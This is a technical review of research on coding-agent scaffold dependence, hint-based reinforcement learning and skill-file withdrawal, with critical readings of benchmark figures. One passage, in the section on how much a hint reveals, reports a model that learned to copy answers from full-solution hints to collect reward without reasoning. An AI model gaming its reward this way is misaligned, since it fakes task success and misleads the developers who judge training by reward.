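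By the paper's own standard, this model also became more dependent on its training scaffold. Without a plan, it scored 3.2 points higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training, and 5.2 points lower afterwards. Its deficit in mini-swe-agent relative to Claude Code grew from 7.4 points to 13.6. Its scores did not fall in any of the three scaffolds, but most of its improvement in Claude Code did not carry over to the other two.

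The researchers argue that planning conventions cause much of the gap between scaffolds. All four scaffolds use the same basic loop, in which the model acts and then sees the result, but they organise planning differently. Liu and colleagues had found that the quality of a coding agent's plan, and how closely the agent follows it, affect its success. Sonnet's plans added 15 points, more than the 8.4 points that SWE-Lego lost when moved from OpenHands to Claude Code.

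The last argument is weak, because plans can raise a score even if missing plans weren't what lowered it. Sonnet's plans would probably help in OpenHands as well, where there is no gap to close. Thangarajah and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving the fine-tuned models a planning step in the scaffolds where they do badly. Nex-N1 rose from 26.2% to 28.0% in OpenCode, still far below the 50.8% it had scored in Claude Code without a plan. Nebius gained 2.2 points in OpenCode and 2.4 in Claude Code. If missing plans were the main problem, these gains should have been much larger.

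The researchers' idea of planning includes the habits that a scaffold encourages from turn to turn, as well as the plan that is missing at test time. There is some evidence that scaffolds shape these habits. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, ran the same models in several scaffolds and counted how often they searched, edited and tested code. Changing the scaffold altered these frequencies much more than reinforcement learning did. But working differently in another scaffold does not necessarily make a model perform worse.

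Scaffolds also differ in the tools they offer, how they parse tool calls, how they divide work into turns and how they shorten long histories. The newer Claude Code release changed some of the tools and turn handling without lowering the model's score, which suggests that the model had not just memorised the details of one release. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not separate the effect of planning from these other differences. Separating them would require changing one at a time, for example by renaming the tools while leaving the planning phase alone.

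### Training in several scaffolds

One remedy for an agent's dependence on the scaffold it trained in is to train it in several. In *OpenForgeRL*, a model trained in three scaffolds scored 45.1% in a fourth, simpler one it had not trained in, compared with 26.1% for the starting model. It is unclear how much the extra scaffolds contributed, because there is no score in the fourth scaffold for the model trained only in ZeroClaw. Nex-N1's results are less encouraging. Although its training data came in many formats, it scored only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

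Le and colleagues also tested their models in a scaffold not used in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on runs from four scaffolds, and compared two ways of grouping runs of the same task in GRPO. One kept each scaffold's runs separate, much as Yuan and colleagues separated rollouts with and without the image, and the other pooled them.

Averaged over the four training scaffolds, scores rose by 0.5 points with separate groups and 0.8 with pooled ones. In the new scaffold, they changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The choice of scaffold affected scores far more, with averages ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. But the model solved few issues in any scaffold, and it learned from a fixed set of old runs rather than new attempts of its own. The study shows that using several scaffolds does not guarantee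 a benefit, though it provides little evidence about stronger models trained on far more data.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes the best counter-example to scaffold dependence, a much larger model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code, in OpenCode, in a scaffold called Pi and in three modes of their own DeepSeek Harness. They tested the finished model on two coding benchmarks, changing only the scaffold.

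| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |

The scores vary by 8.7 points on the first benchmark and 6.5 on the second, far less than those of the fine-tuned models in the DCAS study. Four versions of Claude Code differed by at most 1.4 points on either benchmark. The developers conclude that the model's abilities are not closely tied to one scaffold and credit its varied training data.

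Most of the table doesn't test carry-over to new scaffolds, because the model had trained in those scaffolds. The developers' account of the training doesn't name Codex or mini-SWE. But mini-SWE, where the model scored highest on DeepSWE, resembles the Minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness, since both give the model a single tool for shell commands. Codex is therefore the best test. The model scored about the same there as in OpenCode, which it had trained in, so any penalty for an unfamiliar scaffold was small.

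Size, general ability and varied training could each explain DeepSeek's result. The developers also ran reinforcement learning in a single scaffold, but they do not report how the resulting model performs in the others. Strong general models may vary little between scaffolds anyway. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two such models on 50 tasks in three scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%.

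*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another large model, says that developers who use complete commercial scaffolds for this kind of training cannot vary one part at a time, because the parts are too closely connected. The MiMo team instead built many small scaffolds from the same minimal loop, each with different prompts, tools or ways of handling long histories. These scaffolds could also help show which of these differences causes the losses.

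### What to test and what to train

A developer should test a coding agent in every scaffold it will support, and run the starting model in the same scaffolds for comparison. If a score is low, the developer should first check how many outputs the scaffold could not parse. A translation layer or a few training examples in the right format may fix those, whereas lost skill needs more training. The comparison should also include token use. Vats and Golev found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with little difference in success.

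If the agent does badly in a scaffold that users need, the most direct remedy is to add training runs from that scaffold. Results from *OpenForgeRL* suggest that this need not hurt performance in the original scaffold, where the score rose from 46.0% to 48.5%.

It also makes sense to train the agent to write its own plans, and to include runs in which it carries them out. The agent can then produce a plan, if it has time, when no external one is available. The Plan+Exec model solved 55.8% of the issues with its own plans, about as many as its starting model solved with plans from Opus. If the developer later drops the planning step to save time, the model's solve rate should fall by about 3 points, and it should keep most of what it gained from training. Comparing the model with a copy trained on the same issues without plans would show whether the planning data was worth collecting.

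## Choosing hints that still help once they are gone

Fine-tuning on another model's successful runs supplies correct examples from the start. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find its own successes, and it learns nothing from what researchers call a collapsed group, a GRPO group in which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is

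1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, only 7.7% of the time. If a hint raises the success rate to 30%, the chance of a mixed group rises to 94.2%. The chance is highest when the success rate is 50%, so the best hint for this purpose makes a problem solvable but not easy. A hint that raised the success rate to 99% would bring the chance back down to 7.7%.

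Collapsed groups are mainly a problem for weaker models. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B never solved 40.2% of the training problems during a whole run of GRPO, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B.

A hint can restore the training signal, but the model will later have to solve problems without one. How much of the benefit remains depends on when the model gets hints, which rollouts include them, how much they reveal and which prompt the update uses.

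### When to give a hint

Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, gives the model a hint only after a whole group of attempts has failed. The model first tries the problem eight times without a hint. If every attempt fails, the same model reads a reference solution in a separate prompt and writes a short hint about the procedure. It then tries the problem eight more times with the hint. Hints have three levels of detail, and SAGE moves to a more detailed level only if all eight attempts fail again.

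Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, tested whether this restraint matters. Their method, NuRL, uses hints that the model wrote before training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with different rules for when to use the hints, and tested every version without them.

| Hints begin | Problems with hints | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (plain GRPO) | None | 56.9% | 28.0% |
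| At the start | All | 53.4% | 24.8% |
| At the start | Only after a failed group | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Once GRPO stops improving | All | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Once GRPO stops improving | Only after a failed group | 58.0% | 28.3% |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a model trained with hints on every problem scored more than 3 points lower than one trained with plain GRPO, which uses no hints.

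One likely reason is that hints make easier problems too easy. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model eight times on each of about 26,000 problems. Without hints, it had a mix of successes and failures on 15,838 of them. With the first half of a solution in the prompt, that number fell to 8,157, because the model solved 17,741 problems all eight times. Giving that hint on every problem would have cut the number of groups of attempts useful for training almost in half.

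Giving hints only after the model fails also keeps prompts without hints in training. *Teach to Learn* (2026) writes the loss for such methods as the sum of an ordinary GRPO term for problems without hints and a second term for problems with them. Training therefore still optimizes for unguided success, much as it does when hints are omitted at random, but the hints go to problems the model has failed. The model needs fewer hints as it improves, and Liao and colleagues saw hint use decline during training.

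A faster version, SAGE-Light, sets the hint level from the model's success rate in the previous pass through the data. It never lowers that level, so a problem that has received a hint continues to receive one. Training with SAGE-Light took 1.2 times as long as with GRPO, while training with SAGE took 2.3 times as long. SAGE-Light's average mathematics score was 0.4 to 1.1 points lower than SAGE's.

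Chen and colleagues also recommend waiting until ordinary training has stopped improving before giving hints. In their table, waiting added 2 points on MATH-500 when only failed groups got hints. But SAGE uses hints from the beginning, and on the same Llama model it beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points across six mathematics benchmarks. The case for restricting hints to failed groups is stronger than the case for delaying them.

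### Which rollouts see the hint

When every attempt in a group fails, NuRL makes eight new attempts, seven with the hint and one without. The attempt without the hint is meant to keep all eight from succeeding. Suppose the model solves a problem 90% of the time with a hint and 1% of the time without it. If all eight attempts have the hint, the chance that some succeed and others fail is 57%. If one attempt doesn't have the hint, the chance is more than 99%.

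However, this can produce a misleading signal, which is why Yuan and colleagues compare rollouts only within one condition. If the seven hinted rollouts succeed and the bare one fails, each success gets an advantage of about +0.4 and the failure gets about −2.6. The hinted solutions all get the same advantage, so the model can't learn which of them was better, and the largest correction falls on the only attempt made under test conditions.

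SAGE gives all eight rollouts the same hint. Liao and colleagues criticise *Scaf-GRPO*, which works through three tiers of hints, for mixing rollouts with and without hints in one group. When they reran it, it scored 0.1 to 0.4 points below plain GRPO on all three of their models. Mixing may not be the cause. The hints came from a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, and Liao and colleagues suspect that the hints revealed too much. NuRL also mixes the two kinds of rollout, but its average over six benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than GRPO's. No experiment has changed only the number of rollouts that see the hint.

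### How much to reveal

At the extreme, a hint contains the whole solution. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* describes a model trained with such hints that quickly earned high rewards by writing answers only a few tokens long. It copied the result from the hint, so it could earn the reward without practising the reasoning. Training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the reward.

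Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of hint: an abstract cue about the knowledge a problem requires, the first quarter of a worked solution, an explanation of why the answer is correct, and the answer itself. The more the hints revealed during training, the worse the models did when tested without them. Abstract cues worked best, followed closely by partial solutions. Giving the answer severely damaged performance, despite an instruction in the prompt not to accept it blindly.

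Partial solutions can work well as hints if they are short enough. QuestA, a method from Li and colleagues, puts the opening of a reference solution in the prompt. It starts with half the solution and switches to a quarter after 100 training steps. It keeps only problems that the model solves in at most four of eight attempts with the hint. The researchers trained several copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps each and tested them without hints on five mathematics benchmarks.

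| Hints in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 53.14 |
| No hints | 60.44 |
| Half the solution throughout | 60.26 |
| Half the solution for 100 steps, then a quarter | 63.26 |

The full method scored 2.82 points above the run on the same data without hints and was ahead on all five benchmarks. It passed that run's final score within 1,100 steps. But four of the benchmarks are small competitions, and each score comes from one training run, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

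Giving half the solution throughout training was no better than giving no hints, although that run also used a different selection of problems. Shorter hints made the problems only slightly easier. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 problems without a hint, 3,155 with a quarter of the solution and 143 with half. So for most of its training, the best model worked on problems almost as hard as those without hints. This may explain why a final phase without hints didn't help it, whereas a similar phase was essential for models pretrained entirely on labelled documents.

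*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* introduces HINT, a method whose hints describe only a strategy and give no part of the solution. With Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with strategy hints averaged 42.1% on four mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO and BREAD, which reveals part of a solution, both averaged 39.9%. BREAD adjusts the length of its hints until a group of answers includes both correct and incorrect ones, so a lack of training signal probably does not explain its lower score. The comparison is imperfect because the methods also differ in how they use the hints.

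*H2R* (October 2026) suggests a different conclusion. Tu, Li and Wen used exam problems with three linked parts. The hints for the last part were solutions to the first two, which reveal specific results but not the final answer. They trained models on 105 problems and tested them without hints on 46 others. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Hints in training | Test problems solved |
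|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Correct hints from a different problem | 21.7% |
| Correct hints, in reverse order and without labels | 26.1% |
| Hints written by another model, o3-mini | 34.8% |
| Correct hints, in order | 41.3% |

Hints from the wrong problem made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from the longer prompt or the new reward, which also scores the quality of the reasoning. The gain with o3-mini's hints was 15.2 points (interval 4.3 to 26.1). Reversing two correct hints and removing their labels seems to lower the score by 15 points, which is surprisingly large for such a small change, but the difference is only seven problems. A language model graded the proofs, though two other graders ranked the main conditions in the same order.

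These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding if the important difference between hints is what they leave for the model to do. A solution to an earlier part may contain a lot of mathematics and still leave the hardest step undone.

### Which prompt the update uses

After a hinted rollout succeeds, training can raise its probability either with the hint in the prompt or without it. SAGE keeps the hint in the prompt for the update, so the loss uses the same prompt that produced the rollout, as GRPO assumes. But any improvement on problems without hints then has to come through the shared weights, as it does for the guided half of POPE's training.

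HINT removes the hint before the update, as does *Beacon* (2026), a method for models that use tools to reason about images. Removing the hint trains the behaviour the developer wants, but it treats the rollout as if the model had written it without help. Some steps may contain tokens that are very improbable without the hint, and the update is strongest on such tokens. They may express a valuable idea, but they may also refer to the missing hint.

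The mismatch can also waste training data. GRPO usually uses clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has changed too much. In HINT's experiments, the share of the training signal that came from tokens within the allowed range fell to about 20% for methods that use whole or partial solutions. HINT's share stayed much closer to that of ordinary GRPO. HINT also gives less weight to groups in which many tokens fall outside the range or the changes are erratic. This weighting raised the average mathematics score by 0.7 to 1.6 points on three models.

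Liao and colleagues sampled rollouts with hints and compared keeping the hint in the prompt used for the update with removing it, changing nothing else. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.2 with the hint and 56.5 without it. However, the version without the hint did not correct for the mismatch between the sampling and update prompts, so the result does not rule out methods that do. Agrawal and colleagues' weighting by hint reliance is one such correction, but it gives little credit to successes on the hardest problems.

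The evidence from Ji and colleagues' web-search agents favours the bare prompt, because the agents did much worse without the step that applied guided successes to unguided behaviour. A developer who can train only one version has good reason to start with the hinted prompt, which needs no correction, and to check unguided scores early. If those scores are well below the guided ones, a corrected update on the bare prompt is worth trying.

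### Training a model to write the hints

The best hint for a problem changes as the model learns. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, scores were 2.9 points higher when the current model wrote new hints than when each problem had one fixed hint. Rotating among ten fixed hints recovered only 0.9 points of that difference, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

Xia and colleagues go further and train a second model to write the hints. In their method, HiLL, one model solves problems and another, the hinter, helps when it fails. Each training step works as follows:

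1. The solver makes eight attempts at each bare problem.
2. If all eight fail, the hinter reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four possible hints.
3. The program rejects hints that are badly formatted, too long, or give away the answer or a key calculation. Each of these earns the hinter a reward of −0.2.
4. The solver makes eight attempts with each remaining hint, and the program scores the hint from the results.
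5. The group of attempts with the best hint replaces the failed group, provided that the hint's score is above zero. The solver learns from this group with the hint still in its prompt.
6. The hinter learns by GRPO from the scores of its four hints.

The score has two factors:

reward = [1 − p_hᴳ − (1 − p_h)ᴳ] · exp(−ρ/T)

Here p_h is the solver's success rate with the hint, and ρ is hint reliance per token, with negative values counted as zero. The first factor is the chance of a mixed group. The second gets smaller as correct solutions depend more on the hint, and the constant T, set to 0.3, controls the strength of this penalty.

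Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hint leads to four successes in eight attempts and has a reliance of 0.3. Its reward is 0.99 × 0.37, or about 0.37. Another hint leads to only one success in eight but has a reliance of 0.03, so its reward is 0.66 × 0.90, or about 0.59. HiLL would train on the second hint's attempts, even though the first hint helped the solver more.

The aim is to favour advice such as "try factoring the left-hand side" over a hint that gives the factors. The hints Xia and colleagues print differ in this way. For a problem about the path of a moving intersection point, HiLL's 18-word hint suggested expressing the point in terms of a parameter and eliminating the parameter. A hinter trained without the reliance term wrote 108 words that defined the coordinates and explained which equations to write. The solver succeeded 13% of the time with the short hint and 38% with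 the long one.

In the other example, the problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, and HiLL's hint mentions "a result just above 25". The correct length is exactly 25, so the hint nearly gives away the answer. The filter did not catch it, and the reliance penalty may not either, because reliance is an average over all the tokens in a solution and an approximate answer may affect only a few of them.

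Xia and colleagues compared HiLL with other methods after 500 training steps. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, all without hints.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.8 | 17.8 |
| GRPO | 41.1 | 21.9 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 41.0 | 21.5 |
| SAGE | 42.3 | 23.9 |
| HiLL without the reliance term | 42.7 | 23.7 |
| HiLL | 44.2 | 24.6 |

HiLL scored 3.1 points above GRPO on Qwen and 2.7 on Llama. The reliance term accounts for 1.5 points of that gain on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, HiLL's average was 3.6 points higher than GRPO's on Qwen and 2.2 higher on Llama.

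The comparison between the two versions of HiLL is the most reliable, because Xia and colleagues ran both themselves. They took the other results from Liao and colleagues' paper. In both papers, each score comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen on the same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat too high. Differences of around one point could also be due to chance.

Each HiLL training step also took about 2.6 times as long as a GRPO step on Qwen and 3.8 times as long on Llama, which had more failed groups. The GRPO model trained for the same number of steps, so it used less compute. With 2.6 times as many steps or rollouts, it might have closed part of the gap. Chen and colleagues came closer to an equal budget by giving GRPO 16 rollouts per problem, while NuRL used eight and made another eight only when those failed.

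### Benefit without a measure of dependence

Nearly all of these papers report only scores obtained without hints. They compare the trained model with a control (T0 with C0), which shows whether the hints helped but not whether the model depends on them. Measuring dependence also requires T1, the trained model's score with hints.

The missing score with hints would help explain some of the failures. Chen and colleagues' model did worse than GRPO when it was trained with hints on every problem. If it still did well with hints, it had come to depend on them and would need more practice on problems without them. If it did badly both with and without them, the hints had probably made training too easy to teach it much, and it would need harder problems or weaker hints.

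Tu and colleagues report nearly a full set of scores. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 30% of their problems with correct hints; after training with hints, it solved 41.3% without them. This is strong evidence that the gains carry over to testing without hints. They did not test the trained model with hints, which might raise its score further.

Xia and colleagues found that hint reliance rose steadily during training when the hinter had no reliance penalty and stayed low when it had one. The two solvers were receiving different hints, so this does not show that the penalty made the solver less dependent. A hinter that writes vaguer hints would lower reliance even if the solvers were identical. Testing both solvers with the same hints, and again with none, would show whether the penalty also changed the solver.

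### Moving the hint into the answer

Another approach is to put hints in the text that the model learns to write, so that its prompt never contains any. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) does this with supervised fine-tuning. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to olympiad problems while a tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared its work with a reference solution. When a solution failed, the tutor cut it back to the last useful paragraph and added a hint, rewritten in the model's style, and the model continued from the hint.

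Hints became more detailed when the solver made no progress and less detailed when it advanced. The solver often ignored them at first or abandoned the hinted approach. The researchers therefore prevented the solver from ending its reasoning or writing words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" for 200 tokens after each hint.

They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on about 2,000 of the resulting solutions, and a control on 2,500 solutions that the larger model had written without a tutor. The student saw only the problem in its prompt and learned to produce the whole solution, including the hints. It scored 64.4% on recent AIME competitions, against 60.6% for the control (a gain of 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 6.9). On 45 proof problems, its average rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. A student trained only on the 768 solutions that needed no hints scored lower on both, with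 59.9% and 1.04, so leaving out the solutions that needed hints did not achieve the same result.

With no tutor present, the student wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% of its proof attempts, while students trained without hints never did. These passages followed a fairly fixed pattern, and the steps that came after them were more varied than usual. The student seems to have learned when to pause and consider a new direction, more than the particular ideas in the tutor's hints.

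That habit may not be what raised the scores. On the same problem, attempts with such a passage scored only 0.16 points higher than attempts without one, and the interval almost reaches zero. Too many hints in the training data also hurt performance. When the researchers removed 219 solutions in which even the most detailed hints brought no progress, the student finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts without intervention, up from 820. Fine-tuning another student on the same solutions with the hint tokens left out of the loss would show whether learning to write hints matters or whether the repaired solutions are enough.

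## Withdrawing skill files during training

Unlike a hint, which helps with one problem, a skill file covers a whole class of tasks, so the same text appears in many prompts. Because this advice never changes, an agent can in principle store it in its weights and lose nothing when the file is removed. Lu and colleagues designed SKILL0 to achieve this by starting training with all the agent's skill files in the prompt and finishing with none.

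### How SKILL0 chooses what to withdraw

The main experiment trains a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks. The library holds six skill files. The one on heating, for example, gives the agent four steps: carry the object to the microwave, open the door, put the object in and heat it.

Training lasts up to 180 steps, in three equal stages. The prompt may contain six files in the first stage, three in the second and none in the third. Every ten steps during the first two stages, the training program decides which files to keep:

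1. The agent attempts a set of validation tasks for each file, once with the current files in its prompt and once with no files.
2. The program subtracts the success rate without files from the rate with them. The difference is the file's usefulness.
3. It drops every file whose usefulness is zero or negative.
4. It ranks the others and keeps the most useful ones, up to the limit for that stage.

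GRPO training then continues with the remaining files. If each round of tests uses all 1,000 validation tasks, it takes 2,000 attempts, more than the 1,280 used by the ten training steps between rounds.

### What happens when the files stay

To see whether withdrawal matters, Lu and colleagues trained other versions of the agent with different limits or selection rules. They tested most of them both with and without the files.

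| Files allowed in each stage | Success with files | Success without files | Change when the files go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None at any stage | not tested | 78.9% | |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% | −13.3 |
| 6, 3, 0 (SKILL0) | 86.3% | 87.9% | +1.6 |
| 6, 3, 0, without dropping useless files | 81.6% | 78.9% | −2.7 |
| 6, 3, 0, files chosen at random | 76.6% | 62.9% | −13.7 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% | +0.8 |

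The agent that could keep six files throughout training lost 13.3 points when tested without them. A similar agent that kept every file, useful or not, lost 12.3 points. Without files, the first agent scored 6.3 points below the agent that had never had any, so a developer who planned to remove the files would have done better to train without them.

Almost all of the loss came from two kinds of task. Success at heating objects fell from 95.2% to 25.8%, and success at cooling them fell from 74.1% to 36.7%. The agent that never had files scored 63.6% and 83.2% on the same tasks. Without the files, success rose slightly on two of the other four kinds of task. An average over all the tasks can therefore hide large drops on a few of them.

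SKILL0 scored 9.0 points above the agent without files. Shrinking the limit was not enough to produce this gain, because the agent with randomly chosen files had the same limits and lost 13.7 points. That loss is odd because, if the run followed the full schedule, the agent spent its last 60 steps practising without files and should have learned to manage without them. It is unclear from one run whether random selection caused the loss or the training went badly.

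### How far to trust these results

Lu and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. The losses of 12.3 and 13.3 points are the most reliable figures, because they are large and come from two separately trained agents with nearly the same set-up. The gain of 1.6 points is too small to mean much, since it would amount to about two tasks on a test of 134, a common size for ALFWorld.

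The same problem affects WebShop. Removing the skills raised the success rate from 64.1% to 66.4%, but the test has only 128 tasks, so the gain is three tasks (from 82 to 85). Even if those were the only three outcomes that changed, by chance alone all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The average score, which gives partial credit for a product that meets some of the requirements, fell from 80.9 to 78.6. These results suggest that the agent does about as well without the skills as with them, which is what a developer wants from withdrawal.

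The differences between training runs are harder to judge. When Lu and colleagues tested the files every 20 steps instead of every 10, success on ALFWorld fell from 87.9% to 78.1%, about the level of the agent without files. The method may need frequent tests, but such a large drop from a small change could also mean that results vary a lot between runs.

The comparison between 6, 3, 0 and 6, 6, 6 also changes two things, because SKILL0 both removes files gradually and ends with a long stage without any. Gao and colleagues' models recovered from training with labels after a short final phase without them, with no gradual withdrawal. An agent with limits of 6, 6, 0 would show whether gradual removal matters here, but Lu and colleagues did not train one.

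### Usefulness rises and then falls

In SKILL0, the skill files help little at first because the agent has not yet learned to follow them. Their usefulness grows as the agent learns, then declines towards zero. Lu and colleagues take the decline as evidence that the agent has absorbed the advice.

The decline may partly reflect how they measure usefulness. According to their algorithm, the test with files includes only the files still in use. As the limit shrinks, the prompts in the two tests become more alike, so the gap in results should shrink even if the agent has learned nothing. Testing the agent with the same six files throughout training would avoid this problem.

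Because of the slow start, any rule that drops useless files may drop one just before it would have started to help. A file can seem useless after ten steps because the agent cannot yet follow it.

### Rewarding success without the skill

SKILL0 compares aided and unaided attempts only to decide which skill files to keep, not which attempts to reinforce. A success that needed the skill therefore gets as much credit as one that didn't, a problem Lin and colleagues call "internalization blindness".

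Their method, SKILLC, splits each group. At first, four of the eight attempts at a task have the skill and four do not. An attempt's advantage is then

- with the skill: A + 0.4 × (B − C)
- without the skill: A + 0.4 × (B + C)

A compares the attempt's reward with the rewards in the whole training batch. B compares it only with the rewards of attempts at the same task under the same condition. C is the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it, smoothed over recent steps and scaled, or zero if the skill does not help.

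Suppose three of the four attempts with the skill succeed and one of the four without it succeeds, so C is 0.5 at full strength. If half of the whole batch succeeds, A is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The unaided success then has an advantage of 1.89, and each aided success has an advantage of 1.03. Without C, these advantages would be 1.69 and 1.23. More than half of the preference for unaided success therefore comes from comparing each condition separately.

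If every unaided attempt fails and every aided one succeeds, the formula gives aided successes +0.6 and unaided failures −0.6, instead of +1 and −1. There is still no unaided success to reward, so the agent's first one depends on carry-over from its aided attempts.

SKILLC also uses the gap to control withdrawal. Every ten steps, it measures the gap for each type of task and smooths it over successive tests. As the gap narrows, SKILLC includes the skill in fewer attempts, and when the smoothed gap falls below zero, it removes the skill permanently. Lin and colleagues describe the schedule as entirely data-driven, but on ALFWorld they also impose SKILL0's limits of six, three and zero.

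When tested without skills, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SKILLC scored 90.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 85.9% for one trained with SKILL0. On WebShop, the scores were 74.0% and 70.9%.

These leads are less firm than they look. Lin and colleagues say that each score averages five runs, but SKILLC's ALFWorld scores fit a single pass over 128 tasks. Its scores on the six kinds of task match 23 of 26, 11 of 14, 31 of 34, 18 of 19, 17 of 17 and 16 of 18, which add up to 116 of 128, or 90.6%. If the scores do come from a single pass, SKILLC leads by six tasks, which could be chance.

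SKILLC's advantage also depends on the baseline. Lu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, built on a related model that also takes images as input, scored 89.8% on ALFWorld and 74.2% on WebShop, about the same as SKILLC. In Lin and colleagues' table, GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no skills, scored 90.8% on ALFWorld. SKILLC beats plain GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld but uses about 30% more compute.

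The benefit was also uneven. On tasks with two objects to place, SKILLC scored 88.9%, against 55.5% for SKILL0, but on the simplest tasks, with one object to place, the score fell from 100% to 88.5%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agent already did so well on the simplest tasks that the gap between conditions was mostly noise, and that the method withdrew the skill too early.

Removing parts of SKILLC lowered its ALFWorld score by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Without paired attempts, it scored 87.3%. All of these differences could be due to chance on 128 tasks, so the argument for separating aided from unaided success is stronger than the evidence for SKILLC's way of doing it.

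### Giving skills only where they seem to help

In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent try each task without a skill before deciding whether it needs one. An 8-billion-parameter model makes four attempts, then reads them and writes four possible skills. The program puts at most one of these skills in the prompt for four more attempts, and the agent learns from all eight attempts.

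The program chooses a skill without making new attempts, by checking how each skill changes the probability of the attempts already made. A good skill should make the successes more likely and the failures less likely. The calculation is like hint reliance per token, except that the attempts come from the unguided prompt. The program uses the best skill only if its score is above zero.

On ALFWorld, nearly every task that the agent had failed four times received a skill, and tasks it had solved four times rarely did. Part of this pattern follows from the formula. Attempts written without a skill tend to become less probable when any skill is added, because the skill changes what the model would write. This drop in probability counts in the skill's favour if all four attempts failed and against it if all four succeeded, whatever the skill recommends.

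When the agent retried tasks it had failed four times, this time with a skill, its success rate on them rose by 21.1 points. This overstates the effect of the skills. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it four times in a row 41% of the time, and each later attempt will still have a 20% chance of success without a skill. Four more attempts without a skill would have been the right comparison.

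### Whether the later gains come from the skills

To test whether the agent had absorbed the skills, Zhong and colleagues picked training tasks where skills had helped at an early checkpoint. They measured success on those tasks without skills at that checkpoint and again later. The table compares the rise with the results of plain GRPO, which uses no skills, on the full test sets. ScienceWorld is a text game about science experiments, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

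| Benchmark | Rise on the selected tasks (95% interval) | Rise from plain GRPO on the full test |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 19.7 points (0.0 to 39.5) | 20.4 points |
| ALFWorld | 29.6 points (20.4 to 38.9) | 50.0 points |
| ScienceWorld | 65.0 points (56.0 to 73.5) | 56.9 points |
| τ²-Bench | 16.6 points (10.7 to 22.5) | 14.1 points |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because they cover different tasks and the GRPO figures start from the model before reinforcement learning instead of an early checkpoint. Still, the GRPO figures show that training without skills can produce rises of this size. A proper control would have been an agent trained with plain GRPO and tested on the selected tasks, but Zhong and colleagues do not report one. On WebShop, the interval reaches zero, so the rise itself is uncertain.

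The choice of tasks probably also inflates the figures. A skill is more likely to appear helpful on a task where the agent's unaided attempts were unlucky, and a later test would then show an improvement even if the agent had not changed. Using one set of attempts to choose the tasks and another to measure the early success rate would remove this bias.

The final scores without skills are better evidence. The full method scored 94.8% on ALFWorld and 45.1% on WebShop, compared with 85.6% and 36.5% for plain GRPO. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that learned to write skills but never had them in its prompt when attempting the tasks. It scored 90.3% and 41.5%. About half of the gain over GRPO therefore came without any guided attempts, perhaps because learning to write skills from past attempts is itself useful practice. The remaining 4.5 and 3.6 points are the best estimate of what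 the guided attempts added, though both differences could be due to chance in tests of this size.

Their comparison also includes an earlier method, Evolving-RL, that clearly depends on its skills. Evolving-RL trains an agent to use skills it has extracted from its own experience. The agent scored 41.8% on WebShop with its skills and 27.7% without them, which is almost 9 points below plain GRPO.

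### Fixed and adaptive schedules

The simplest schedule is fixed regardless of how well the agent performs. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the chance that a prompt includes worked examples falls linearly to zero by the end of training. This needs no extra tests, but it applies the same schedule to easy and hard skills.

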